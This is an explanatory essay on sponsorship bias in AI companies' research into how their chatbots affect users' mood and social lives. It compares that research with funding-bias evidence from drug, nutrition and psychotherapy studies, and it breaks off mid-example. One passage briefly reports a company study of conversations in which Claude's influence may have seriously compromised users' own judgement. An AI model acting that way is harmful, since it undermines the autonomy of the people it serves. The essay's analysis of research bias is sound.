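# Sponsorship bias when AI companies study the psychological effects of their own products

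## Company studies of chatbot users and the problem of the funder

Sponsorship bias is the systematic tendency of research to reach results or conclusions that suit its funder. Much of the evidence for it comes from medicine and nutrition, where drug makers and food companies fund many of the studies of their own products. Companies that make AI chatbots now similarly run or fund much of the research on how chatbots affect their users' mood and social lives, and they hold most of the data that others would need to check it.

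The psychological effects of chatbots matter because so many people use them. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, each week. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, cites a Pew survey in which 14% of American adults reported using chatbots for companionship or emotional support. The commission found growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with emotional harm, but little population-level evidence yet that particular design features cause it.

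On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published *Wellbeing and AI use*, a study of about 2,000 Claude users. It found that how users approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it has reason to welcome that finding. The finding may also be correct, since some research on video games and smartphones has had similar results. But Anthropic chose the question, supplied the users and published the answer, and readers cannot tell from the result alone whether an outside researcher would have reached it too.

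### Bias, fraud and conflict of interest

Sponsorship bias can occur without anyone inventing or falsifying data. Suppose a company runs four honest studies of its chatbot, three of which find a benefit and one a harm, and publishes only the three. Every published number is correct, but the public still gets a false picture. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe a range of ways technology companies can sway research on their own products, and point out that most involve no fraud or other legal violation.

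A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge fairly but also stand to gain from one answer. The conflict exists before any data come in, whether or not it later affects the work. Declaring it warns the reader but does not change the work. At the top of Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, a column about research by OpenAI, the author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a rival company. Readers can take that into account, but they cannot tell from it whether the column is wrong, or in which direction.

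Sponsorship bias is a pattern in results that is usually visible only across many studies. If 18 of 20 company studies report reassuring results and only 10 of 20 independent studies of the same products do, something has probably skewed the company results. The comparison does not show which of the 18 would have had different results with another funder.

### Four kinds of company study

A company study here means research on a product's users that the product's maker runs, co-runs or funds. The four main kinds differ in how much control the company has.

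In a usage-log study, the company analyses stored conversations, usually with software that sorts them into categories. In 2025 Anthropic did this for what it called affective conversations, in which people came to Claude for things such as personal advice, counselling or companionship. It did not examine the reinforcement of delusions or extreme patterns of use. To protect privacy, the researchers looked at clusters of conversations from many users and did not follow individuals over time. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reported that Anthropic itself said this approach makes emotional dependency difficult to study.

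A company can also run a trial with a university. In a 2025 trial described by Platformer, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. University researchers share the work and the credit, while the company still supplies the product.

Grants to outside academics put more distance between the company and the research. In *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), OpenAI committed $5 million to studies of how AI affects people aged 13 to 17, in awards of up to $1 million. Applicants must disclose industry funding and other conflicts of interest, and a panel of OpenAI's own experts and advisors chooses the recipients.

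Finally, companies run safety tests on their own models. The company defines what a good reply would be, scores the model's replies against that standard and publishes the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies falling short of the company's standard by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health. Such a score measures the chatbot's replies, and finding out how those replies affect the people who read them requires a different kind of study.

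### How to read a trial

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot makes people lonelier. It checks its logs, surveys some users, and finds that 30 in 100 heavy users are lonely, compared with 10 in 100 light users (these numbers are invented). The chatbot may have caused the difference, but it is equally possible that lonely people went to the chatbot for company. The company cannot tell which explanation is right from this data.

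A randomized trial can test whether using a chatbot changes how lonely people feel. For example, researchers might recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign 1,000 to use the chatbot every day for a month and 1,000 to go without it. Random assignment should make the two groups similar at the start, in loneliness and in other respects, so the researchers can attribute a clear difference at the end of the month to the chatbot. The comparator is what the product is compared with. In this example it is no chatbot at all, but it could also be a rival product or an older version.

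Before the trial starts, the researchers name a primary outcome, the one measure they will use to answer their main question. Here it is the share of people who score above a fixed cutoff on a loneliness questionnaire after a month.

At the end of the month, 120 of the 1,000 chatbot users are lonely, compared with 100 of the 1,000 people who did not use a chatbot. The chatbot users are therefore 1.2 times as likely to be lonely (12% divided by 10%), a figure called the risk ratio.

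Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5 times in 100 if the product had no effect. With groups of 1,000, chance would produce a gap of this size or larger about 15 times in 100, so the result is not significant. This does not show that the chatbot is harmless, because the data are compatible with a risk up to about 50% higher as well as one slightly lower. With ten times as many people and the same percentages, the risk ratio would still be 1.2, but the result would be clearly significant. A company that would prefer not to find a harm can therefore make a significant result less likely by keeping the trial small.

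The 5-in-100 convention is also why researchers have to choose their primary outcome before they see the results. If a chatbot has no effect on anybody and a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the team has roughly a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result by luck. If the team can choose its primary outcome afterwards, it can choose one that was significant only by luck.

The choice of comparison group can change the message just as much. If a third group of 1,000 people used last year's version of the chatbot and 160 of them ended up lonely, the new version would have a risk ratio of 0.75 against the old one (12% divided by 16%), a statistically significant difference. The company could then truthfully announce that its new chatbot reduces loneliness by a quarter compared with the old one. It could also truthfully say that it found no significant difference between using the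 chatbot and not using one, even though the group with no chatbot had the fewest lonely people.

### Incentives on both sides

Mills Rodrigo (2026) argues in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that chatbot companies have a financial incentive to keep users on their platforms as long as possible, and that this incentive will intensify as they try to become profitable. A flat monthly fee weakens the incentive somewhat, because every further reply adds to the company's computing costs. Even so, these companies want to attract users and keep them coming back, and a finding that heavy use harms people would be bad for that growth.

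It would also be bad in court. On 14 October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and that the company had deceived adults (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). California's attorney general sued in November over what the state calls deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The sums can be very large. Two months before the eight states sued, Meta settled claims over children's safety on its social media platforms for $18 billion, according to Levy.

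OpenAI cited its own data in its response to the eight states. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Outsiders cannot readily check either figure. The average would also be under 15 minutes if 95 teenagers in 100 spent five minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other five spent three hours, and a study of harm would need to find those five.

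Companies also have incentives to be candid, because a reputation for safety is worth money and publishing an unwelcome result can help earn it. Axios, for example, describes Anthropic as pitching Claude as a more responsible alternative to ChatGPT. When OpenAI and MIT reported that heavy ChatGPT use was associated with loneliness, Platformer wrote that OpenAI deserved "real credit" for doing the research and publishing it openly. Anthropic has published unwelcome findings too, including those in *Disempowerment patterns*, on conversations in which Claude's influence may have seriously compromised a user's own judgement.

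Some employees follow their conscience even when it harms their employer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Other employees try to influence the industry from inside. Sandhini Agarwal, one of the OpenAI researchers on the MIT project, told Platformer that the work was meant to nudge the industry towards taking wellbeing into account.

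Companies also want to find out where their products fail so they can fix them. This motive is probably strong, but it gives them only a weak reason to publish the faults they find, since an engineer can fix a chatbot from a confidential memo. The main commercial reason to publish is reputation, but reputation can also discourage publication, because a company known for safety has more to lose from a bad result.

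### How AI differs from drugs

A drug company that pays for a trial of its own product faces the same temptations as an AI company studying its own chatbot, but it does not usually control the rest of the trial. Doctors at hospitals and clinics enrol the patients and record what happens to them, and another laboratory can measure blood pressure with its own instruments. The pill also stays the same throughout the trial.

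An AI company owns both the product and the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a situation in which only oil and gas companies had the data on fossil fuels and the climate, with convincing legal reasons to keep them private. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* drew on 1.5 million conversations, whereas Jared Moore of Stanford University and his collaborators analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people to study how delusions develop in real chats, as Mills Rodrigo reports. Moore's research has relied in part on a Canadian organisation that collects logs from people who have been through delusional episodes. A company may keep control of its data even when it works with outside researchers. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses on its own system for teams at Stanford and Oxford, using about 250,000 Claude conversations for each team, after its legal and privacy staff had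 reviewed the teams' set-ups.

The company often owns the measuring tool too. Researchers can't read a million conversations, so they use a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories such as "emotional reliance". The classifier is often a language model, the kind of system that also powers the chatbot. Anthropic has used its own Claude 3.5 Haiku to judge the sentiment users express. On an OpenAI health test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded answers, including its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Its grades agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors agree with each other, which is some reassurance about the tool's accuracy, but the company still controls how its own product is measured.

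Lastly, the company can change the product in the middle of a study. This is often a good thing, and it would be wrong to leave a known dangerous fault in place until a trial finished. But people in a month-long trial may then start with one chatbot and end with another. By the time the results appear, the company can also reply that the version studied is gone, and outsiders who want to repeat the study may have no way to access it.

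### Where a funder can act

A funder can influence a study at four stages:

- The question. The company decides what to study and, when it gives grants, whom to pay. It can ask how users' habits relate to their wellbeing and never ask what its own design choices do to them.
- The comparison. The company or its partners choose the comparator, the participants and the length of the trial. A few weeks may be too short for a harm that builds up over years.
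- The measurement. Somebody has to pick the primary outcome, define what counts as "emotional reliance" and set the bar for statistical significance. In a usage-log study the company usually does all of this.
- The publication. The company can decide whether a result appears, when, and in what words. Scientists at technology companies generally need approval to publish, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues note. Academics with a grant have more freedom, but the terms matter: OpenAI requires a final report to the company from everyone who receives one of its teen development grants, and encourages them to publish their findings without making it a condition.

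## How much funding changes results in medicine and nutrition

Most drug trial reports name the funder, so researchers can group trials by funder and count how often the results in each group favour the product. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of such studies since the mid-1990s. There are probably still too few studies of chatbots and wellbeing for such a count. The figures from medicine and nutrition are therefore the best available guide to how large the problem might be, although some apply to chatbots much better than others.

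### Drugs and medical devices

The standard estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with studies with other funding. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked. If 50 in 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 in 100 industry studies would. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.17 to 1.37. The risk ratio for favourable overall conclusions was a little higher, at 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51).

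Industry studies were also less likely than independent studies to have conclusions that agreed with their own results (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). Only six papers measured this, but it is a good reason to read a company study's results before its summary.

Readers of chatbot research will often care most about harms, but the review has little evidence on them. Only four papers had compared how industry and independent studies reported harms. The risk ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so industry studies might report reassuring results on harms almost three times as often as independent studies, or about a third less often. The Cochrane reviewers describe the harms results as similar for the two groups, but they also rate this evidence as very low quality.

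The reviewers used the standard tools for judging a trial's risk of bias to check whether poor methods explain the better results in company studies. They found no difference between industry and other studies in how researchers randomized patients, concealed the next assignment from staff, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Industry studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who is getting which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks cannot explain. Those checks were not designed to catch a weak comparator, for example, or a trial that was never published. A company's chatbot trial could therefore pass every item on a quality checklist and still be biased in the company's favor.

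Sharing a trial's cost with other funders may reduce sponsorship bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both shares may be high partly because successful trials attract more citations. Companies may also keep their most promising products for trials they fund alone, which could explain some of the gap.

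### Do companies just test better products?

The main objection to all such counts is that company trials may succeed more often because company drugs are better. Late-stage trials are expensive, so a company has good reason to pay for one only when earlier tests went well. If that explains the gap in results, the gap is real but doesn't come from bias.

Researchers can partly deal with this by comparing commercially funded trials with other trials that ask the same question. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined studies that made this comparison within meta-analyses, which pool trials on one question. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerate the benefit. Across 2,725 trials, the ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), which is not a statistically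 significant difference.

That average combines two kinds of study. Some looked only at whether a company paid for the trial, and their ratio was 1.06, with no sign of exaggeration. Others looked at whether the company was likely to have influenced the trial. Their ratio was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), so trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated the benefit by about 12% on average. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this split in advance but call for others to confirm the result. If it holds up, a funder's control over a trial affects the results more than its money does, and an AI company that designs, runs and analyses its own study has about as much control as a funder can have.

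A larger project, COMFIT, has assembled 4,936 trials from 554 meta-analyses. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, a conference abstract by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, reports a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from the largest of the project's 17 sources. This again suggests a modest exaggeration.

These ratios, which look smaller than Cochrane's 1.27, measure something different. Cochrane counted how often studies favoured the product, and the later work measured how much larger the benefit appeared. A small exaggeration can make a borderline trial statistically significant, so it can produce a much larger change in the number of favourable reports.

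Whether funding shifts results across many studies is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from trials of psychiatric drugs. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that researchers should abandon the notion of funding bias, and that one cannot simply assume industry-funded studies produce different results from others.

### The same drugs with different sponsors

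In 1993 the drug company Wyeth introduced an antidepressant called Effexor. Over the next decade and a half it paid for 14 trials comparing Effexor with Prozac, made by its rival Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of them. Three more trials of the same two drugs had other funding, and Effexor did better in only one.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) applied this comparison to antidepressants and antipsychotics in general. Using 509 published randomized, double-blind trials, she compared how each drug performed against the same competitor in trials that involved the drug's maker and in trials that did not. Because the drug and its competitor stay the same, neither a better drug nor a weaker competitor can explain a gap between the two sets of results.

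For example, in trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that its maker sponsored, an average of 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31% on a placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In trials that its maker did not sponsor, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. The estimated effect of sponsorship for that comparison is the difference between the two leads, 14 points.

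Oostrom converted the results into standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, to combine many drugs and rating scales. Sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's lead over the placebo or the weakest treatment in the trial, about half the average lead of 0.35. On average, drugs beat the other treatments by a statistically significant margin 24% of the time, and sponsored drugs were 10 percentage points more likely to do so.

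She also found that the objection about better products is partly true. Companies tend to test more effective drugs, and they choose weaker drugs for comparison. Both practices inflate a simple count like Cochrane's, but the sponsorship effect remained after she accounted for them.

The funding effect is even harder to explain away in trials where companies tested their drugs against each other. When Oostrom looked only at drug pairs that only industry had tested, the effect rose to 0.25 standard deviations. Each company's trials tended to favour its own drug, even though two rival drugs cannot each be better than the other.

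The estimate is reliable only if trials of the same pair of drugs are comparable apart from who funded them. Sponsored and unsponsored trials were similar in size, length, dosage and the severity of patients' illness, but they may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The effect fell to 0.10 when Oostrom gave larger trials more weight, and it was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone.

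In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to require preregistration, a public plan filed before a trial enrols patients. In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to then and about 0.07 in later ones. It almost disappeared among preregistered trials, but only 12% of the treatment groups came from such trials, and the comparison between preregistered and other trials was significant only by a looser standard than usual. Norms and laws on reporting results were changing in the same years, so preregistration may not explain the whole decline. It is still a plausible remedy, because Oostrom attributes most of the effect to which trials were published.

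Oostrom's study is the drug evidence most relevant to chatbots. Psychiatric trials measure mood and behaviour with rating scales, and Oostrom points out that these leave more room for judgement than laboratory tests do. A company that measures loneliness or emotional reliance has at least as much room for judgement.

### Food and drink

Nutrition studies also resemble chatbot studies in that both concern daily habits people choose, and the usual worry is that the habit slowly harms them. A company therefore benefits if researchers find no harm or find the evidence too weak to say.

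Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, examined 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the researchers graded the conclusions without knowing who had funded the studies, and another classified the funders without knowing the conclusions. The difference by funding source was clearest among interventional studies, such as those in which people consumed a drink and researchers measured the effect. None of the 16 funded entirely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the 19 without industry funding.

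Across all types of article, Lesser and colleagues report an odds ratio of 7.61 for a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. The confidence interval runs from 1.27 to 45.73, so the true ratio could be small or very large.

An odds ratio is also easy to misread. It compares odds (favourable studies divided by all the others) and can be far larger than a risk ratio. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, reviewed 500 articles on meat and health and described studies with industry ties as 16 times more likely to favour meat. That figure is an odds ratio, adjusted for the design and quality of the studies. Conclusions were favourable in 69% of the studies with industry ties and 9% of those without, so studies with ties were about eight times as likely to favour meat.

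An eightfold gap is still large, but bias may not explain all of it, because Teimouri and colleagues did not adjust for which health effect each study examined. An industry study showing that beef is a good source of protein and an independent study linking beef to cancer could both be right.

Differences in subject are less of a problem when everybody is answering the same question. Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, looked at 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. A systematic review gathers and weighs the existing studies on a question, so these reviewers were drawing on much of the same evidence. The 17 reviews contained 18 conclusions:

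| Reviewers' ties to food companies | Found that sugary drinks may cause weight gain | Found the evidence insufficient or contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 1 | 5 |
| No ties | 10 | 2 |

Reviewers with ties to the industry were five times as likely as those without to reach the conclusion that suited it (confidence interval 1.29 to 19.34). Four of the reviews had company funding, and three of them stated that the company had no part in choosing or interpreting the studies. If those statements are accurate, reviewers may favour a funder even when it does not interfere in their work.

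When two groups of reviewers disagree, either could be biased, since independent researchers have prejudices too. In this case, later evidence suggests that the reviewers without ties were closer to the truth. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues note that the two largest and best trials in children support the link with weight gain, as does a newer review.

Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight show a similar split. In a correction to their earlier paper, Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020) report that 18 of 22 reviews by authors with a financial conflict of interest reached favourable conclusions, compared with 1 of 9 by authors without one.

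These large figures come from a few disputed products. *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) pooled eight reports covering 340 nutrition studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.31 times as likely to have favourable conclusions, but the difference was not statistically significant because the confidence interval (0.99 to 1.72) just includes 1.

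Much of the apparent conflict between this result and the others comes from how researchers present the numbers. Its risk ratio of 1.31 is almost identical to Cochrane's 1.34 for drugs and devices, which is statistically significant mainly because it is more precise. The drinks studies also look less extreme on this scale. All 16 industry-funded interventional studies avoided an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 12 of the 19 independent ones, a risk ratio of about 1.6.

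The choice of product probably explains much of the remaining difference. Lesser and colleagues chose drinks because their health effects were controversial and the industry was large and profitable. An average over many foods includes less controversial products, whose makers have less to defend. *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions*, a position paper from the Academy of Nutrition Sciences, similarly states that bias is not necessarily greater in studies with food-industry sponsors, but cites artificially sweetened drinks and weight as a case where researchers have reported it. AI companies are now defending their products in court against claims of psychological harm, so the findings on disputed drinks are probably a better guide to their situation than the average across foods.

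There is much less evidence that sponsorship changes the results of nutrition studies than that it changes their conclusions. Chartres and colleagues found two reports that tested whether sponsored studies had more favourable statistical results, and neither found a link. A third report found that industry-sponsored studies of soft drinks reported smaller harmful effects on energy intake and body weight.

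### Psychotherapy and mental-health apps

Psychotherapy researchers have studied a related bias that can occur without a corporate sponsor. A researcher who invented a therapy or trains others in it usually believes it works. Psychologists call this belief allegiance.

*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) compared trials with and without an author who had an allegiance to the therapy being tested. The 240 trials came from 30 meta-analyses, which kept each comparison within one type of question. The overall ratio was 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66), where a ratio above 1 means that the therapy looked better when a researcher had allegiance to it. The ratio was 2.39 (1.15 to 4.99) when the researcher had developed the therapy and also supervised or trained the trial's therapists, but that figure comes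 from only six meta-analyses.

The effect was not statistically significant for cognitive behavioural therapy, the most common treatment in the sample (ratio 1.07). It also disappeared in trials that checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as intended. As with drugs, the overall quality of the trials did not explain the effect.

Researchers may favour a therapy because it really is better. *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, by Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, describes this as the main criticism of the idea that allegiance causes bias. A middle possibility is that a therapy's inventor trains and motivates therapists unusually well, so patients in that trial really do improve more. The result would then be accurate for that trial but too optimistic for an ordinary clinic.

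*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* argues that allegiance is better understood as the ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas than as a deliberate attempt to skew results. One remedy is for supporters of each therapy to plan and supervise their own side of the trial. Researchers at AI companies may have the same tendency, especially if they joined because they thought the technology would help people. They also have a financial stake through their salaries and often shares.

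Trials of mental-health apps can involve both a developer's belief in the product and a company's money. An early example is a 2017 trial of Woebot, a chatbot that offers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Kathleen Kara Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile ran the two-week trial with 70 young adults. Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot. Half the participants used the chatbot and the others received an e-book about depression. Symptoms of depression fell more among the chatbot users, while anxiety fell in both groups.

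That result may be sound. The figures from psychotherapy do not transfer directly to apps, because Dragioti and colleagues left out web-based treatments. A researcher's allegiance has one less way to affect an app trial, since there are no therapists to inspire and the software behaves the same way whoever runs the trial. The developer can still choose the participants, comparator and trial length, and can send reminders that ordinary users would not get.

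### Which field is the best guide?

No field matches chatbot research on every point. Psychiatric drug trials measure similar outcomes, but they are double-blind. People in a chatbot trial know whether they are talking to a chatbot, so their hopes and fears about AI can affect their questionnaire answers. Drug trials also usually try to show that a product works, whereas an AI company accused of causing harm needs only to find no clear sign of it. That is easier, especially in a small study, so funding may change results more in chatbot research than the drug figures suggest.

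The research on sugary drinks involves the kind of claim most similar to those in AI companies' studies of their own products. A finding of insufficient evidence suited the drinks industry, and it could also suit an AI company. But anyone can buy a soft drink and test it, and independent researchers had enough evidence to contradict the industry's reviewers. Outsiders who study chatbots often lack the conversation logs they would need.

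Psychotherapy is the closest in substance to chatbot use, because the treatment is a conversation and nobody can blind the patient to it. A therapy's developer who also supervises the therapists is in much the same position as a company that trains its chatbot and then studies it. The estimate for that situation is one of the least certain.

The drug and nutrition reviews roughly agree on a risk ratio of about 1.3, so that is a reasonable starting assumption for chatbots. The ratio could well be higher when the company controls the whole study, and it could be lower if the company has a record of publishing bad news about itself.

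### How far to trust a finding of "no harm"

A ratio of 1.3 does not tell a reader what to believe after seeing one study, but a little arithmetic can help. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a chatbot does or does not make its heavy users lonelier. Independent studies of the question are good but imperfect. If the chatbot is harmless, 90 in 100 of them report no harm. If it is harmful, 30 in 100 still report no harm, perhaps because they were too small to detect it. (These numbers are invented.)

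In a hypothetical set of 200 independent studies, 100 test harmless chatbots and 100 test harmful ones. Of the 120 studies that report no harm, 30 are wrong. A reader who sees one such report should therefore lower their estimate of the probability that the chatbot is harmful from 50% to 25%.

Next suppose that a company runs the studies, and that half of those that would have reported harm report no harm instead, whether or not the chatbot is harmful. The number of studies reporting no harm rises from 90 to 95 for harmless chatbots and from 30 to 65 for harmful ones. Of the 160 studies that now report no harm, 65 are wrong, so the reader should lower the probability of harm only to 41%.

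The company's studies report no harm 1.33 times as often as the independent ones (160 divided by 120), which is very close to the ratio the Cochrane reviewers found for favourable conclusions. The table shows what happens if the company's influence is weaker or stronger.

| Share of harm findings that become "no harm" | "No harm" reports compared with independent studies | Probability of harm after one "no harm" report |
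|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 times as many | 25% |
| One in ten | 1.07 times as many | 29% |
| Half | 1.33 times as many | 41% |
| Nine in ten | 1.60 times as many | 48% |

The ratio in the last row is about the same as in the interventional studies of drinks. At that ratio, a company's report of no harm is almost no evidence of safety, because it lowers a reader's estimate of the probability of harm only from 50% to 48%.

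Readers need not discount a company's report that its product causes harm in this way. If half of the harm findings were lost, 35 of the 100 studies of harmful chatbots would still report harm, along with 5 of the 100 studies of harmless ones. The probability of harm would then be 88%, the same as after an independent report of harm. This assumes that the company's influence removes findings of harm but never adds them, which seems likely because such findings could hurt its sales.

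Repeating a study helps more when an independent group does it. In the example with a ratio of 1.33, three company studies that all reported no harm would lower the probability of harm to 24%, about as far as a single independent study would. That holds only if the three studies' errors are unrelated. If the company uses the same classifier or the same four-week limit each time, the later studies may repeat the first one's error. After the company's first study, an independent study that also reported no harm would lower the probability from 41% to 19%.

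## Which questions get asked and which researchers get paid

An independent study can correct a company's study only if somebody asks the same question and has the money to answer it. A funder can influence both without changing any results, by paying for research on some questions and not others, or by paying researchers whose methods already tend to give the results it likes. The field as a whole can then be biased towards the funder even if every study in it is honest. Some of the best-documented examples come from food companies.

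### Sugar, fat and exercise

In the 1960s most nutrition scientists who linked diet to heart disease blamed fat, while a minority suspected sugar. In *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), Cristin Kearns and two colleagues used internal documents to show that a trade group, the Sugar Research Foundation, had paid for a 1967 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The review, by three Harvard nutritionists, blamed fat and cholesterol and played down the evidence against sugar. The nutritionists did not disclose the funding, and the rules of the time did not require it.

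The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer dispute the impression that the sugar industry bought a conclusion. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarises their case. The Harvard group had just finished a study, paid for by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry learned of the findings only later, and then paid the same scientists to review the literature.

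Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018), in *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, reply that the scientists' earlier beliefs are irrelevant because the review applied a double standard to the evidence against sugar. Johns and Oppenheimer answer that nobody has shown the review would have been different without the money. The order of events is also less clear than they suggest, because the industry had been quietly funding Fredrick Stare, one of the three reviewers, since 1944, according to *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*.

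If Johns and Oppenheimer are right, the sugar industry could still have gained by choosing which scientists to fund. Even if the Harvard scientists would have written the same review unpaid, the industry chose to pay scientists who doubted the case against sugar instead of scientists who believed it. Kearns and her co-authors report that in the 1970s the foundation also stopped funding research after its early data strengthened the case against sugar.

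Coca-Cola spent $1.5 million to create the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of academics whose message was that obesity comes from an imbalance between calories and exercise. This message takes attention away from what people eat and drink. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola’s ‘war’ with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) examines the company's 2014 proposal for the network. The company proposed that the network "change the conversation" about obesity and act as an "honest broker". It advised offering "alternative solutions" rather than attacking opposing views directly.

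The company's research funding had a similar emphasis. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, found 389 articles from 2008 to 2016 that acknowledged money from the company or certain affiliates. They used software to sort the articles by topic, and more than half were about energy balance, physical activity, diabetes or obesity. The academic with the most articles had received about $5.4 million to study energy balance.

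A Coca-Cola executive also helped choose the topics for the company's sponsored researchers at the 2012 and 2014 congresses on physical activity and health, according to emails analysed in *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health*. Coca-Cola had said in a memo that it had no role in the topics at the 2012 congress.

Exercise is good for people, and many of these studies may be sound. In their 2025 paper on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this kind of funding "industrial distraction" because it pays for true findings about other causes of a harm. Their example is tobacco companies promoting research on how asbestos causes lung cancer.

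### How industrial selection works

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how a company can shift a field by funding researchers whose honest methods already favour its product. Their main example is a class of heart drugs.

Around 1980, cardiologists believed that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress the irregular beats. A group around Bernard Lown at Harvard checked whether patients on the drugs lived longer, which takes years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, checked whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker method. When one of its early supporters found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

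The researchers who kept their funding published a lot. They wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard even among cardiologists without company funding. In 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had already killed tens of thousands of people or more.

Corruption does not explain this well. Morganroth had favoured the quick method before the companies hired him, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. To check that money could mislead a field without changing anybody's mind directly, Holman and Bruner built a computer model with 20 simulated researchers. It works in four steps:

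1. The researchers use varied methods. They are comparing a drug that succeeds 45% of the time with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, but each measures success differently. To some of them, the drug looks better than no treatment.
2. A company funds selectively. It pays only researchers whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as 3 percentage points.
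3. The funded researchers produce more. Each researcher starts with 50 to 100 trials per round, and company money adds, for example, another 20.
4. More output brings more influence. Researchers update their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts, so whoever runs more trials has more effect on the others. From time to time somebody leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher. The most productive researchers are the most likely to be copied.

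In the model, company funding made the research community less likely to settle on the better option, even though no researcher changed methods because of the money. More funding reduced that likelihood further. The effect disappeared when all researchers used the same method from the start, because the company could no longer select researchers by their method.

In the model, a public agency that rewarded the most productive researchers made the bias worse, because company money had already made some of them productive. The agency did better when it ignored company-funded work in judging a researcher's output.

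A simpler example with invented numbers shows how the bias builds up. Suppose a chatbot harms its heavy users, and 100 researchers are studying it. Half run four-week trials, which detect the harm 20% of the time. The other half follow people for years and detect it 80% of the time. At first, each researcher publishes one study. Then a company funds only those who run short trials, and they publish three each. When all the researchers retire, the next generation takes up each method in proportion to the number of studies published with it.

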